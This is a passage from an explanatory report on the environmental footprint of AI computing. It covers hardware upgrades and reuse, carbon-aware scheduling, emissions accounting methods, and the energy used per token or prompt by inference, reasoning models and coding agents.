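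The yearly saving depends on the workload and the grid as well as on the hardware:

yearly operational saving = work per year × (old energy − new energy per unit of work) × carbon intensity

Twice the work or twice the carbon intensity therefore halves the time a new machine needs to repay its manufacture.

López-Rauhut and colleagues tested upgrades on the same server and 2021–2026 workload as in their comparison of software habits, but with regular updates and the server off when idle. The server dates from 2019 and started with one RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer GPU. In the first scenario, the owner replaces the card in 2021 with an RTX A6000, which adds 253 kg of embodied emissions. The yearly savings below, and the time they take to offset the embodied emissions, are calculated from the study's totals. "Busy" is the share of the day the old card was working at the start.

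| Country and initial use | Average saving per year | Time to repay 253 kg | Change in six-year emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, busy 90% of the time | 241 kg | 1 year | −18% |
| Poland, 30% | 80 kg | 3 years | −8% |
| Germany, 90% | 125 kg | 2 years | −13% |
| Germany, 30% | 42 kg | 6 years | 0% |
| Sweden, 90% | 7 kg | 35 years | +18% |
| Sweden, 30% | 2 kg | Over 100 years | +23% |

In Sweden, no realistic amount of use would justify the new card on climate grounds. Even if it were in use 90% of the time, it would need to last 35 years.

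The operational saving was only about 26% in each country, although the newer generation was roughly twice as efficient in the direct tests. This is probably because the A6000's advantage depends partly on a faster form of attention that PyTorch included only from version 2.0, so for the first part of the period the owner did not get the full benefit of hardware whose manufacture had already caused emissions.

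### The second upgrade and the new server

In another scenario, the owner replaces the A6000 in 2024 with an RTX 5000 Ada, which adds another 227 kg. In Germany, the six-year total is 10% higher at low use than with the original card, and 10% lower at high use.

The second of these figures is misleading as a case for upgrading twice. At high use, the first upgrade cut the total from 3,872 to 3,373 kg, but the second raised it to 3,482 kg. The newest card saved only about 39 kg a year compared with the A6000, so it would have needed almost six years to offset the emissions from its manufacture, and it had only three. Each upgrade should be compared with the machine it replaces, not with an earlier one. Even in Poland, the second upgrade only broke even at high use.

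The study counts all the new hardware's embodied emissions by the end of 2026, as if the owner then threw it away. A card used until 2030 would look better. The rule accounts for this because a longer life raises the number of years on the right-hand side.

Replacing the whole server along with each card led to much higher emissions than replacing the card alone. Six-year emissions in Germany were 51% higher than with the old hardware at high use and 130% higher at low use. Each new server adds about 1,180 kg of emissions, and the study assumes that the server itself saves no electricity. The measurements support this assumption for this workload, because the GPU did nearly all the computation. Servers with processors from 2014 to 2020 differed little in efficiency, and newer ones weren't consistently more efficient.

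A growing workload strengthens the case for a first upgrade, but not always for a second. When the German workload started low and doubled every three years, one upgrade cut emissions by 9% and two cut them by 5%. When it started high, the original card couldn't handle the load, and two upgrades produced 2% lower emissions than one.

How the owner uses the spare capacity affects emissions more than any of these choices. When the daily workload grew enough to keep each new card busy 90% of the time, emissions in Germany rose by 4.7 tonnes, about nine times the saving from the best upgrade there.

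The same rule can give very different results in data centres, because they keep chips busy and the gaps between chip generations can be larger. Moving work from the TPU v5p to Ironwood saves 517 g of operational emissions per exaFLOP, against 17 g of embodied emissions from making the new chip. Ironwood would offset its embodied emissions after about 3% of its lifetime's work, or roughly a tenth if Google's clean energy purchases are counted. This assumes that both chips do similar jobs and that Google retires the old ones, since keeping them running as well would leave no saving to offset the new chip's embodied emissions.

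### Water and metals

None of these upgrades saves water or metals overall. The A6000 cut the server's operational water use by about 26% but raised its embodied water use, which arises mostly where the chips are made, by 21%. López-Rauhut and colleagues weight water by how scarce it is in each place. In those units, six years of electricity for the busy German server used 191 litres, while making the original hardware used about 330,000. The upgrade therefore saved 50 litres in Germany and added around 70,000 elsewhere.

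Metal depletion rose by 10% with one new card, 19% with two, and 266% when each new card came with a new server. Running a card consumes almost no metal, so there is no operational saving to offset these increases, however heavily the card is used.

Falk and colleagues dissolved parts of an A100 in acid and measured the elements to work out how much each component contributed to the card's environmental impact. The heatsink, a block of metal that carries heat away from the chip, was 98% copper by weight. It caused 80% of the card's mineral and metal depletion in manufacture and 91% of its cancer-related toxicity, but the processor and memory caused 82% of the greenhouse gases. A lighter or reusable heatsink would therefore save a lot of metal but reduce emissions very little.

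Upgrading hardware to save carbon means more mining and more water use. That may be reasonable in Poland if the machine is busy. In Sweden, upgrading increases carbon emissions, mining and overall water use, although it saves a small amount of water locally.

### Longer lives and second-hand chips

Keeping hardware for longer spreads its embodied emissions over more work. Falk's team assumed that an A100 lasts three years, while *GreenLLM* (2024) puts a GPU's lifetime at five to seven years. If Kuma lasted three years instead of six, its embodied emissions would rise from 23 to 46 g per GPU-hour, which is more than the emissions from its electricity use on the cleanest grids.

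There is disagreement about how embodied emissions should affect daily decisions. *Core Hours and Carbon Credits* (2025) reports an argument that these emissions are already spent, so an operator with several machines should run each job on the one with the lowest operational emissions. For a single job, that is correct. It counters that counting embodied emissions encourages operators to keep machines longer and so buy fewer new ones. It proposes assigning users more of these emissions while a machine is new, so that users of older machines receive a smaller share. *CarbonSim* (2026), a simulator for upgrade decisions, compares the same kind of front-loaded allocation with an even one. Neither allocation changes the emissions from manufacturing, so they help only if they delay a purchase.

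Using second-hand chips avoids the emissions from making new ones, but their electricity use can cancel the benefit. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes serving a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on discarded V100s that cost $60 each. Whether this saves carbon depends on the job. By a rough calculation, V100s running at the speed and power reported for GPT-3's training need about 5.3 times as much electricity for the same work as the H100s in the first section's worked example. For each H100-hour of work, they would use 4.7 kWh more and avoid 23 g of embodied emissions, if Kuma is typical. Reuse would therefore lower emissions only if the electricity supply emitted less than about 5 g/kWh, or 13 g/kWh if the V100s ran at twice GPT-3's utilisation. *DumpsterCluster* gives a figure of around 10 g/kWh even for a fully renewable supply, so old V100s are a poor choice for heavy training almost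 anywhere.

Older chips are better suited to lighter work. When a model generates text for a few users, its speed depends mainly on how fast the chip reads parameters from memory, and older chips are not as far behind on this measure. An H100 reads 3,350 GB per second and a V100 reads 900, so matching one H100 takes nearly four V100s, which together draw only about 23% more power. By the same calculation, reusing older chips would then produce lower emissions on grids below roughly 90 g/kWh, such as Sweden's but not Germany's or Poland's. *GreenLLM* uses this difference by splitting the work of serving a language model between newer and older GPUs.

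Selling an old card lowers emissions only if the buyer would otherwise have bought a new one. If the buyer would have gone without, the sale adds the emissions from the card's electricity use. The Dell assessment put the benefit of recycling at 1.8% of embodied emissions, so using hardware productively for another year saves far more than recycling it.

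## Does it matter where and when a model runs?

Training on a very clean grid instead of an average one can cut a run's operational emissions by more than 95%, while waiting for cleaner hours on the same grid usually saves less than 10%. The table shows emissions for the running example, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes 59,000 H100-hours to train, using the average carbon intensities of three grids from about 2020 to 2022.

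| Grid | Carbon intensity | Emissions with a PUE of 1.1 | Emissions with a PUE of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 16 g/kWh | 1.0 t | 1.4 t |
| United States average | 429 g/kWh | 28 t | 38 t |
| United Arab Emirates | 600 g/kWh | 39 t | 53 t |

*On the Limitations of Carbon-Aware Temporal and Spatial Workload Shifting* (Sukprasert, Souza and colleagues, 2023) gives the Swedish figure, along with averages of 280 g/kWh for Europe and 368 g/kWh for the world. Sweden is therefore an exception even in Europe, and moving from the average grid worldwide to the average European one would cut emissions by only 24%. The ninefold gain from location in the 2022 framework likewise depended on choosing an unusually clean site.

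### How much does the building matter?

Patterson and colleagues claimed in 2022 that moving from a company's own server room to the cloud cuts energy use by a factor of 1.4 to 2. They cited an average PUE of 1.58 across the industry in 2020 and about 1.1 for cloud providers, which gives a factor of 1.44. To halve energy use through PUE alone, the company's server room would need to have a PUE of 2.2.

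Other figures from that period suggest smaller savings. Lakim and colleagues report a PUE of 1.5 for their own cluster, 1.35 for a supercomputer in Luxembourg and 1.11 for Google. Moving to a site with a PUE of 1.1 would cut energy use by a factor of 1.36 from the cluster and 1.23 from the supercomputer. These numbers are several years old, so a developer should ask for the current PUE of both sites before counting on a saving. If a data centre is already at 1.1, even perfect cooling and power conversion would save only 9%.

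### Waiting for cleaner hours

The carbon intensity of electricity varies during the day with the supply of wind and solar power. Carbon-aware scheduling uses forecasts of this variation to delay a job, pause it, or send it to another site.

In *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances*, Dodge and colleagues (2022) measured the electricity used by 11 training jobs. They then used a year of data from 16 regions of Microsoft's cloud to calculate how much waiting would have reduced each job's carbon emissions. The table shows the average reductions for four of the jobs.

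| Job | Normal length | Start up to 24 hours later | Pause, and finish up to 24 hours later | Pause, and take up to twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 0.4 hours | 25.9% | 27.1% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning a small BERT | 6 hours | 14.5% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| Pre-training a small BERT | 36 hours | 3.4% | 8.5% | 11.0% |
| Part of a 6-billion-parameter model's training | 192 hours | 0.5% | 2.5% | 11.4% |

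A short job can run entirely during the hours of the day when electricity is cleanest, but an eight-day job runs through clean and dirty hours whenever it starts, so shifting it cuts emissions little unless it can pause often. The estimated savings are upper limits, because the researchers assumed perfect forecasts and pauses that used no time or energy.

Sukprasert and colleagues found similar limits. Allowing jobs to finish 24 hours later cut emissions by an average of 8.4%, but by only about 3% for jobs lasting a week. Even a year's delay cut them by just 34%. Savings are larger in places with a lot of solar power. Hanafy, Sukprasert and colleagues calculate a saving of 29.2% in California for jobs with an extra 24 hours, in *Untangling the Carbon-Cost Tradeoffs and Stampede Effect Challenges in Cloud Computing*.

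Simulations of whole data centres give much lower figures. In *OpenDC-STEAM*, Niewenhuis, Talluri and colleagues (2026) replayed the records of three computing centres with electricity data from 158 regions, letting each job wait up to 24 hours. Operational emissions fell by an average of 2.85% for a Google cluster, 2.06% for a Dutch research centre, and 0.74% for an Italian supercomputer where over 90% of jobs used GPUs. Earlier studies had treated each job separately, but in this simulation many delayed jobs competed for the same machines once the electricity became clean, and some still ran on high-carbon electricity. Machines also kept drawing power while idle.

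Some apparent savings from delaying jobs come mostly from using more efficient chips. In *CATS* (2026), a simulator of AI data centres with several types of GPU, delaying jobs cut emissions by 16.1% compared with a scheduler that preferred the fastest chips. Compared with a scheduler that ran jobs locally and chose more efficient chips, delaying jobs cut emissions by only 1.7%, while moving them between regions cut emissions by 27.8%.

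There is little evidence from working data centres. *Shaved Ice* (2025) cites Google's finding that scheduling lowered its data centres' power use by 1% to 2% during the most carbon-intensive periods. The cut in total emissions must have been smaller, since the delayed work still used electricity later.

### What do idle chips cost?

Pausing the 6-billion-parameter model cut emissions by 11.4% only if the job could take twice as long. The chips could then spend as much time waiting as working, and if they drew more than 11.4% of their working power while waiting, that extra energy use would cancel the saving.

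For the running example on average US electricity, an 11.4% saving is 3.2 tonnes. But doubling the length of the run would add 59,000 chip-hours of waiting, which account for 1.4 tonnes of embodied emissions at the 23 g per GPU-hour estimated earlier for the Kuma cluster. Drawing about 65 W per chip while waiting, including its share of the server, would cancel the remaining 1.8 tonnes of savings. The single-GPU server that López-Rauhut and colleagues measured drew 80 W when idle.

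An operator could give the chips other work during the pauses, but that work would run when electricity is more carbon-intensive. Reordering the jobs on a cluster that is always full doesn't change its total emissions much. Waiting helps most when the operator has spare machines and can switch them off.

However, spare machines add emissions of their own. In Niewenhuis and colleagues' simulation, removing the machines that the Italian centre didn't need cut its total emissions by 12%, or by 5% when it kept enough spares to cover breakdowns. Both savings are larger than the average saving from delaying jobs.

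Data centers can also use batteries to store low-carbon electricity for later, instead of rescheduling the work. In the same simulations, batteries cut total emissions by an average of 3% to 5%, but they raised emissions in about a third of regions, where manufacturing the batteries emitted more than using them saved.

### Why training is easier to move than serving

Training has no users waiting for a response, so developers can choose a distant site before it starts. Sending a language model's training data there uses little energy. Two trillion tokens at four bytes each are about 8 TB, which would use about 51 kWh to transfer at Lakim and colleagues' estimate of 6.4 kWh per terabyte. That is less than 0.1% of the energy for training. Network energy matters more for jobs that process more data per hour of computing. In *The Effect of the Network in Cutting Carbon for Geo-shifted Workloads*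 (2025), the most data-heavy job almost never benefited from moving once network emissions were included.

Moving a run that has already started is harder, because each new site has to load the model and restart the software. Wiesner, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed LLM Pretraining During Renewable Curtailment Windows*, tested this with a 561-million-parameter model and three clusters of four A100s. Each cluster trained only when electricity data for its assigned region suggested curtailment, which means turning down wind or solar plants because the grid can't use all their power. When two were active, they trained separately and averaged their parameters every ten minutes.

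Splitting the training across clusters used 37.7 kWh, compared with 36.0 kWh at a single site, and produced a model of about the same quality. Wiesner and colleagues calculated emissions of 1.38 kg, or 5% to 12% of those from training in one region. However, they chose regions with frequent curtailment and replayed past electricity data instead of placing the clusters there. Exchanging parameters also took up nearly two of every ten minutes, and larger models have more parameters to send.

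Operators can't hold requests until electricity is cleaner, because users expect an answer within seconds. As *Dissecting the Carbon-SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (2026) explains, operators can only send the requests elsewhere. Hanafy and colleagues calculate that moving interactive work within Europe could cut emissions by 63% while adding 17 milliseconds of delay.

Long conversations are harder to move to another site because the cached keys and values from earlier messages are stored at the original one, a problem that *Context Is Not Free* (2026) examines. The model described in the section on architectures needs 0.5 MB of cache per token, so a 10,000-token conversation takes up 5 GB. A new site would have to receive that cache or process the conversation again.

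### Average or marginal intensity?

Average intensity is a grid's total emissions divided by the electricity it supplies. Marginal intensity is the emissions per kWh from the power plant that increases its output to meet an added load. Suppose a grid gets 90% of its electricity from hydropower at 24 g/kWh and 10% from gas at 500 g/kWh. Its average intensity is 72 g/kWh, so the running example's 65 MWh would produce 4.7 tonnes by that measure. If a gas plant supplied all the extra electricity, the marginal figure would be 32.5 tonnes. If a dam supplied it using water that would otherwise have been spilled, the marginal figure would be at most 1.6 tonnes.

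Marginal intensity is better in principle for deciding whether to run a job now or later, because it estimates how the decision changes emissions. But nobody can observe which power plant responded to a single job, so the figure depends on a model of the grid. Average intensity is easier to check, and the emissions it assigns to each user add up to the grid's total. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the main standard for corporate carbon accounts, uses averages.

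The choice between marginal and average intensity affects the evidence above. Dodge and colleagues used marginal intensity and got 200 g/kWh for their cleanest region, more than ten times Sweden's average. Wiesner and colleagues' 1.38 kg is also a marginal figure, based on an intensity of 37 g/kWh. If the average intensity during those hours was 300 g/kWh, the same run's emissions would be 11 kg using the average.

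Neither measure is enough for choosing the site of a new data centre. Its demand for electricity will last for decades and may lead companies to build new power plants, an effect that short-term marginal figures leave out.

### Location-based or market-based accounting?

Location-based accounts use the average carbon intensity of the local grid, while market-based accounts use the electricity a company has bought by contract. A company can buy power directly from a wind farm, or buy certificates that let it claim renewable generation that may be far away. The table shows what a developer could report for the running example on average US electricity.

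| Method | Electricity claimed as clean | Reported emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based | None beyond the grid's own mix | 28 t |
| Market-based, matched over a year | 65 MWh | 0 t |
| Market-based, matched in 80% of each hour's use | 52 MWh | 5.6 t |

All three results can describe the same run on the same grid. If the certificates came from a dam that would have operated anyway, buying them lowered the reported emissions without changing the actual emissions. Location-based accounting avoids this problem, but it gives a company no credit for paying for a new wind farm. Market-based accounting does give that credit, and a long contract can help the farm's owner raise the money to build it. Patterson and colleagues argue that technology companies' purchases have substantially increased renewable generation.

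Annual matching also lets a company count surplus solar power from noon against gas power used at midnight. The electricity a data centre uses therefore often differs from what its owner has bought, as the International Energy Agency (IEA) explains in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). Google and Microsoft aim to match their use hour by hour by 2030. The IEA finds that matching 80% of use hourly can cost about the same as annual matching, while getting close to 100% costs more because it requires storage.

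Developers should always report the location-based figure and add the market-based one if they have contracts. They should also say whether the contracts paid for new plants and whether the matching was annual or hourly.

### Limits of clean supply

One developer can move a run to Sweden with little effect on the grid there, but the effect would be large if the whole industry did the same. Hanafy and colleagues found that if many customers sent their work to the same clean regions or hours, peak demand there could rise about tenfold. A data centre that expanded to meet those peaks would need more chips, many of which would be idle the rest of the time. The extra demand could also exceed the supply of clean electricity and bring fossil-fuel plants into use.

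Contracts for renewable electricity do not remove this limit. The IEA reports that data-centre companies have signed contracts equal to almost half the sector's current consumption. Yet it expects renewables to generate just over a third of data centres' electricity in 2030, with gas supplying about 30% and coal about 20%.

Developers can build a data centre in one to two years, but in some areas a grid connection takes longer, so some plan to generate their own power from gas. One project in Tennessee installed more than 400 MW of gas turbines, then reduced their use after it got a 150 MW grid connection.

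The IEA estimates that data centres could have 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas capacity by 2030, mostly in the United States. This would meet only 9 to 20 GW of demand, because turbines break down and need maintenance. A 1 GW data centre therefore needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines. The forecast is uncertain, since three-quarters of the capacity the IEA tracked by satellite had not reached site preparation by February 2026.

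Burning gas releases about 200 g of CO2 per kilowatt-hour of heat, so a turbine that is 40% efficient, as the IEA assumes, emits about 500 g per kilowatt-hour of electricity, before counting methane leaks. The running example would release about 33 tonnes on such a turbine, compared with 28 on the average US grid. If on-site turbines met 9 to 20 GW of demand at the IEA's assumed load factor of 70%, they would release roughly 28 to 61 million tonnes a year. For comparison, Hanafy and colleagues cite an estimate of 182 million tonnes for the electricity used by all data centres in 2024.

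## What lowers the emissions of a model in use?

The energy a language model uses for an answer depends mainly on how many users share each pass through its parameters and how many tokens the answer takes. Operators can cut energy per token more than tenfold by serving many users at once, but reasoning models and agents can process so many more tokens that they use more energy than this saves.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

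A language model answers in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. In the second, called decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

During prefill, the chip reads each parameter from memory once and uses it for every token in the prompt, which keeps the arithmetic circuits busy. When it decodes for a single user, it has to read all the parameters again for every new token. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *Only Accepted Tokens Count*, cite figures for a chip of the H100's generation that show how unequal the two costs are. Reading one byte from memory takes about 93 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and one 16-bit operation takes about 0.5. For a model with 8 billion parameters stored in 16 bits:

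memory energy per token ≈ 16 billion bytes × 93 pJ ≈ 1.5 J

arithmetic energy per token ≈ 16 billion operations × 0.5 pJ ≈ 0.008 J

Ma and colleagues measured 3.1 J per token for Qwen3-8B, a model of this size, when it served one user on an H100. Most of the remainder is probably energy the chip uses while it waits for data.

Decoding usually takes most of the energy used to produce an answer. In *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations*, Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2025) found exceptions only when the output was very short, as in text classification.

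### Serving many users at once

Batching lets the chip read the parameters once to generate a token for each of many users. Ma and colleagues measured GPU energy and speed.

| Model | Energy per token, 1 request | Energy per token, 64 requests | Reduction | Time between one user's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.10 J | 0.081 J | 38-fold | 9.4 ms, rising to 11.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.64 J | 0.136 J | 41-fold | 15.4 ms, rising to 17.9 |
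| Gemma 4 31B | 12.65 J | 0.521 J | 24-fold | 33.2 ms, rising to 56.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B (mixture of experts) | 1.60 J | 0.192 J | 8-fold | 5.3 ms, rising to 25.6 |

The mixture of experts gains least because added requests bring more of its experts into use.

The test favoured batching because all the requests arrived together, had prompts of under 20 tokens and produced exactly 512 tokens. Real answers vary in length, and with simple batching a finished request's place in the batch stays empty until the longest request ends. Continuous batching fills that place with a new request straight away.

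Fernandez and colleagues used records of real requests to estimate how much energy vLLM, a widely used serving program, saves compared with an unoptimised PyTorch set-up. vLLM cut GPU energy by 73% and 72% for two sets of conversations, but by 38% for code completion. The coding requests had long prompts and a median output of eight tokens, so most of the work was probably prefill (processing the prompt), which uses the chip well even without optimised software. Commercial services already use optimised software, so these savings are mainly available to organisations that run their own models.

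Batching also depends on when requests arrive. *Understanding Efficiency* reports that controlling their timing cut energy per request by a factor of up to 100. A company with work that can wait, such as summarising a day's documents, can submit it all together.

The need for fast responses limits how much energy an operator can save. Fernandez and colleagues found that spreading Llama 3.1 8B over four GPUs cut the response time for a single request by 61% but raised energy use by 55%. Chat text needs to appear only as fast as people read, so chat operators can often accept a slower setting. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that measures many settings and picks the one that uses the least energy within a chosen time limit. It sometimes cut energy use by more than 40% without changing the model's calculations.

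Operators can also slow the chip's clock while the chip waits for memory. When Ma and colleagues limited an H200 to 1,500 MHz, it used 4% to 11% less energy per token, and throughput fell by 3% to 7%. Much lower clock speeds reduce throughput more.

### Fewer bits and stored context

Quantising a model's parameters from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory traffic they need during decoding, but the chip also has to convert and rescale numbers, and this extra work can outweigh the saving. Chung and colleagues compared 8-bit and 16-bit versions of the same models at equal batch sizes.

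| Requests in the batch | Comparisons in which 8 bits used less energy | Median change in energy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 | +30% | +13% to +56% |
| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | +1% | −12% to +32% |
| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | −11% | −29% to 0% |

A quantised model takes up less memory, so an operator whose batches are limited by memory can serve more users at once. Comparisons at equal batch sizes leave out this benefit. Quantisation is therefore most useful on a busy server or for a model that would otherwise need another chip. A developer should also check the quality of the quantised model's answers.

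Caching lets a server reuse stored keys and values instead of repeating prefill when a later request begins with the same text, such as a company's standard instructions. But the chip still has to read those keys and values for every token it generates. *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (2026) found that this made energy per token rise steeply with context length in models with standard attention. It rose less with grouped attention and stayed almost constant when a sliding window was added.

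### When does guessing ahead save energy?

Speculative decoding lets one read of the parameters produce several tokens for the same user:

1. A cheap program or small model, called the drafter, guesses the next few tokens.
2. The main model checks all the guesses in one pass.
3. It keeps the guesses up to the first one it disagrees with, then adds one token of its own.

The main model has to check every guess, including those it rejects. With one user, this takes little extra energy because the arithmetic circuits are mostly idle. In a large batch they are already busy, so checking wrong guesses uses energy that could have produced useful tokens.

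Ma and colleagues measured a median energy saving of 54% for a single request when they used the best drafter for each of 11 models. At 64 requests, the best drafters saved 15% to 52%. Poorer drafters used more energy than they saved, and a simple one that copies earlier text did so on nearly every model. In tests by Fernandez and colleagues, using a separate small language model as the drafter saved up to 29% at small batch sizes but increased energy use by 26% at a batch size of 128.

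The energy a drafter saves also depends on the type of text. One drafter for Qwen3-Coder had 5.9 tokens accepted per check on code but only 2 to 3 on conversation. At 64 requests, it cut energy use by 51% on code but increased it on conversation. Operators should therefore test a drafter on their own traffic and measure energy as well as speed. *Benchmarking the Energy Savings with Speculative Decoding Strategies* (2026) reports two methods that made a 13-billion-parameter model answer faster but use more energy.

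Larger batches are the better choice where users can wait. A single request with speculative decoding used about as much energy per token as an ordinary batch of two to eight requests.

### What Google measured for Gemini

Laboratory tests like these leave out idle machines and building cooling. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, August 2025) includes both in its measurement of Google's Gemini assistant. Google recorded power at the machines' power supplies, added the data centre's overhead and divided by the number of prompts. Google reports 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt in May 2025.

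| Component | Energy per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| Processors and memory of the host machines | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle machines kept ready for peaks and failures | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 Wh | 8% |

The total includes the small models that classify and route prompts. It excludes training, data storage, outside networks and users' own devices.

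Google also used a narrower method that counted only active AI chips in the most efficient tenth of its data centres. The result was 0.10 Wh, lower by a factor of 2.4. Leaving out the other components accounts for a factor of 1.7, and choosing the best sites for 1.4.

Google reports emissions of 0.03 g of CO2e per prompt, with 0.023 g from electricity and 0.010 g from hardware and other sources. It says this total fell 44-fold between May 2024 and May 2025.

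| Change over the year | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Improvements to the models | 23-fold |
| Better use of machines | 1.4-fold |
| **Energy per prompt** | **33-fold** |
| Lower market-based carbon intensity | 1.4-fold |
| **Emissions from electricity** | **47-fold** |
| Emissions from hardware and other sources | 36-fold |
| **Total emissions per prompt** | **44-fold** |

The study attributes the gains to mixtures of experts, quantisation, speculative decoding, smaller models distilled from larger ones, and newer chips. It doesn't divide the 23-fold factor among them, so other companies can't tell from it which practice to copy first.

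The starting point was also high. A 33-fold fall to 0.24 Wh implies about 8 Wh in May 2024, well above the 3 Wh that an early outside estimate gave for ChatGPT in 2023. Operators of a service that was already efficient could not expect a similar fall.

### How far can the Gemini figure be trusted?

Google's measurement is the most complete that any large provider has published in this form, but the median it reports does not show how much energy the most demanding prompts use. Google calculates the average energy per prompt for each model, ranks the models by that average, and reports the average for the model that serves the middle prompt. Suppose nine-tenths of prompts used 0.24 Wh and the rest used 5 Wh. The median would still be 0.24 Wh, but the mean would be 0.72 Wh, and only the mean gives the right total when multiplied by the number of prompts. The reported figure can also drop suddenly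 if the middle prompt moves to a smaller model, even if the most demanding prompts use as much energy as before.

Google argues that the median better represents a typical user because a few long prompts and little-used models would dominate a mean. That is reasonable for someone who asks short questions, but the median is less useful for estimating the emissions of the whole service. The figure also covers only text, not generated images or video.

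The carbon figure depends heavily on Google's electricity contracts. It uses a market-based intensity of 94 g/kWh, while the location-based average for Google's data centres was 345 g/kWh. At the location-based average, a prompt would release about 0.09 g, nearly three times as much. Location-based intensity fell by only 6% between the two years Google compares, so clean energy purchases account for most of the 1.4-fold improvement in market-based intensity. The choice of intensity doesn't affect the energy saving, and on a location basis electricity emissions would still have fallen about 35-fold.

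Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, reports a similar objection to Google's water figure, which leaves out the water that power plants use.

For *TokWatt*, a database of published estimates, Bahi (2026) began a search in late October 2026 and found per-query figures from only three companies, Google, OpenAI and Mistral. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh, but he didn't explain the method. Mistral reported 1.14 g of CO2e for a 400-token answer from its Large 2 model. That is over 30 times Google's figure, but the two companies used different models and accounting methods, and Mistral didn't disclose the energy used.

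Outside estimates can fill some of the gap. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* estimates closed models' energy use from measurements of open models with similar performance. Its default scenario assumes on-site gas power at 640 g/kWh and a PUE of 1.45. For the same computing energy, those assumptions give about nine times the electricity emissions that Google's figures do (94 g/kWh and a PUE of 1.09).

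### Reasoning, video and agents

A short chat answer is now among the least energy-intensive uses of generative AI. Bahi adjusted published estimates to cover the server and the data centre's overhead, then took the median for each task.

| Task | Energy | Range | Multiple of a chat answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 | 1 | Seven estimates, including Google's |
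| One image | 1.2 Wh | 0.63–13 | 3.6 | Three estimates |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 | 14 | Ten estimates, nine from one modelling study |
| Short video clip | 124 Wh | 4.3–944 | 360 | Three estimates for open models |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 Wh | 60–290 | 440 | One estimate from an analyst's own use |

Direct measurements indicate that reasoning greatly increases energy use. Across the models that Chung and colleagues tested on B200 chips, answering a science problem with reasoning used 25 times as much GPU energy as an ordinary conversational response (4,625 J compared with 184 J). The reasoning answers were about ten times as long, and long answers require smaller batches, which raised the energy per token.

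Image and video generators begin with random noise and refine the whole picture over many steps, so their energy use depends on the number of steps, the resolution and the number of frames. In Chung and colleagues' tests, generating a video used between 7 and 322 Wh of GPU energy. A model with 5 billion parameters used more energy than a model with 14 billion, largely because its frames had 2.6 times as many pixels. Users can avoid much of this energy use by making drafts at low resolution and rendering only the chosen one at full quality.

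Agents are programs in which a model works towards a goal by calling tools and reading the results, often over hundreds of steps. At each step the model must take account of everything that came before. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Of the 0.99 billion tokens in 752 tasks, 94.8% were stored context that the model read again. It re-read 260 stored tokens for each token it wrote.

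Nobody outside the provider can meter this work, and the estimates differ by a factor of 25. One estimate in the table uses per-token figures from *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026).

| Method | Energy for re-reading stored context | Total | Per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoLogits, a public calculator | None | 10 kWh | 13 Wh |
| Couch's figures, main conversation only | A tenth of that for new input | 63 kWh | 83 Wh |
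| Vartziotis and colleagues' model | Rises with both context and answer length | 250 kWh | 330 Wh |

The EcoLogits estimate must be too low for this kind of work, because reading stored context does take energy. The highest estimate may be too high, because its developers checked their model on requests with 500 tokens of input, while a typical request here had about 154,000. Bahi's estimate of 150 Wh lies between the two, which makes it plausible but doesn't confirm it.

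In the same analysis, starting each task in a new conversation would have cut the estimated energy by about 60%. The average amount of stored context read per step grew 5.3-fold over a session but only 1.4-fold within a task, so most of that context came from earlier tasks. This estimate assumes nothing else changes, but an agent that has lost useful context might need extra steps to find it again.

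Simpler agents can also lower emissions. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared several designs on software tasks and found that more complex ones generally used more energy but rarely performed better overall. Comparisons should also count the energy used on failed attempts. In *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026), Mistral Small 24B finished every task but got only 76% right, so it used 31% more energy per correct result than per finished task.

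### Shorter answers and smaller models

Shorter answers save energy because the energy used in decoding is almost proportional to the number of tokens generated. In the 2025 benchmark, Mistral Large's answers were on average 36% longer than those of another Mistral model given the same prompts. Developers can train models to be concise, and users can ask for a short answer or turn off reasoning for simple questions, though the saving disappears if the user has to ask again.

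Routing sends easy queries to a small model and hard ones to a large model. Ma and colleagues report that, with 64 requests at a time, Qwen3-4B used 0.052 J per token and Gemma 4 31B used 0.521 J. If a router sent 70% of queries to the small model, the average would be 0.193 J per token, 63% less than sending every query to the large model. This assumes answers of equal length and ignores the router's own energy.

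A cascade does not need to predict which queries are hard, because it tries the small model first and passes failures to the large one. With the same 70% success rate, the average energy use would be 0.208 J, a saving of 60%. At these energy levels, a cascade saves energy as long as the small model succeeds more than about 10% of the time. A person or an automated check still has to recognise the small model's failures.

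Both methods need enough traffic to keep the small model busy. Qwen3-4B used 1.77 J per token when serving one request at a time, more than three times as much as the 31-billion-parameter model used when serving requests in batches of 64. A small service that divides its traffic among several models could therefore use more energy than one that keeps a single larger model busy.

### Is it better to run a model at home?

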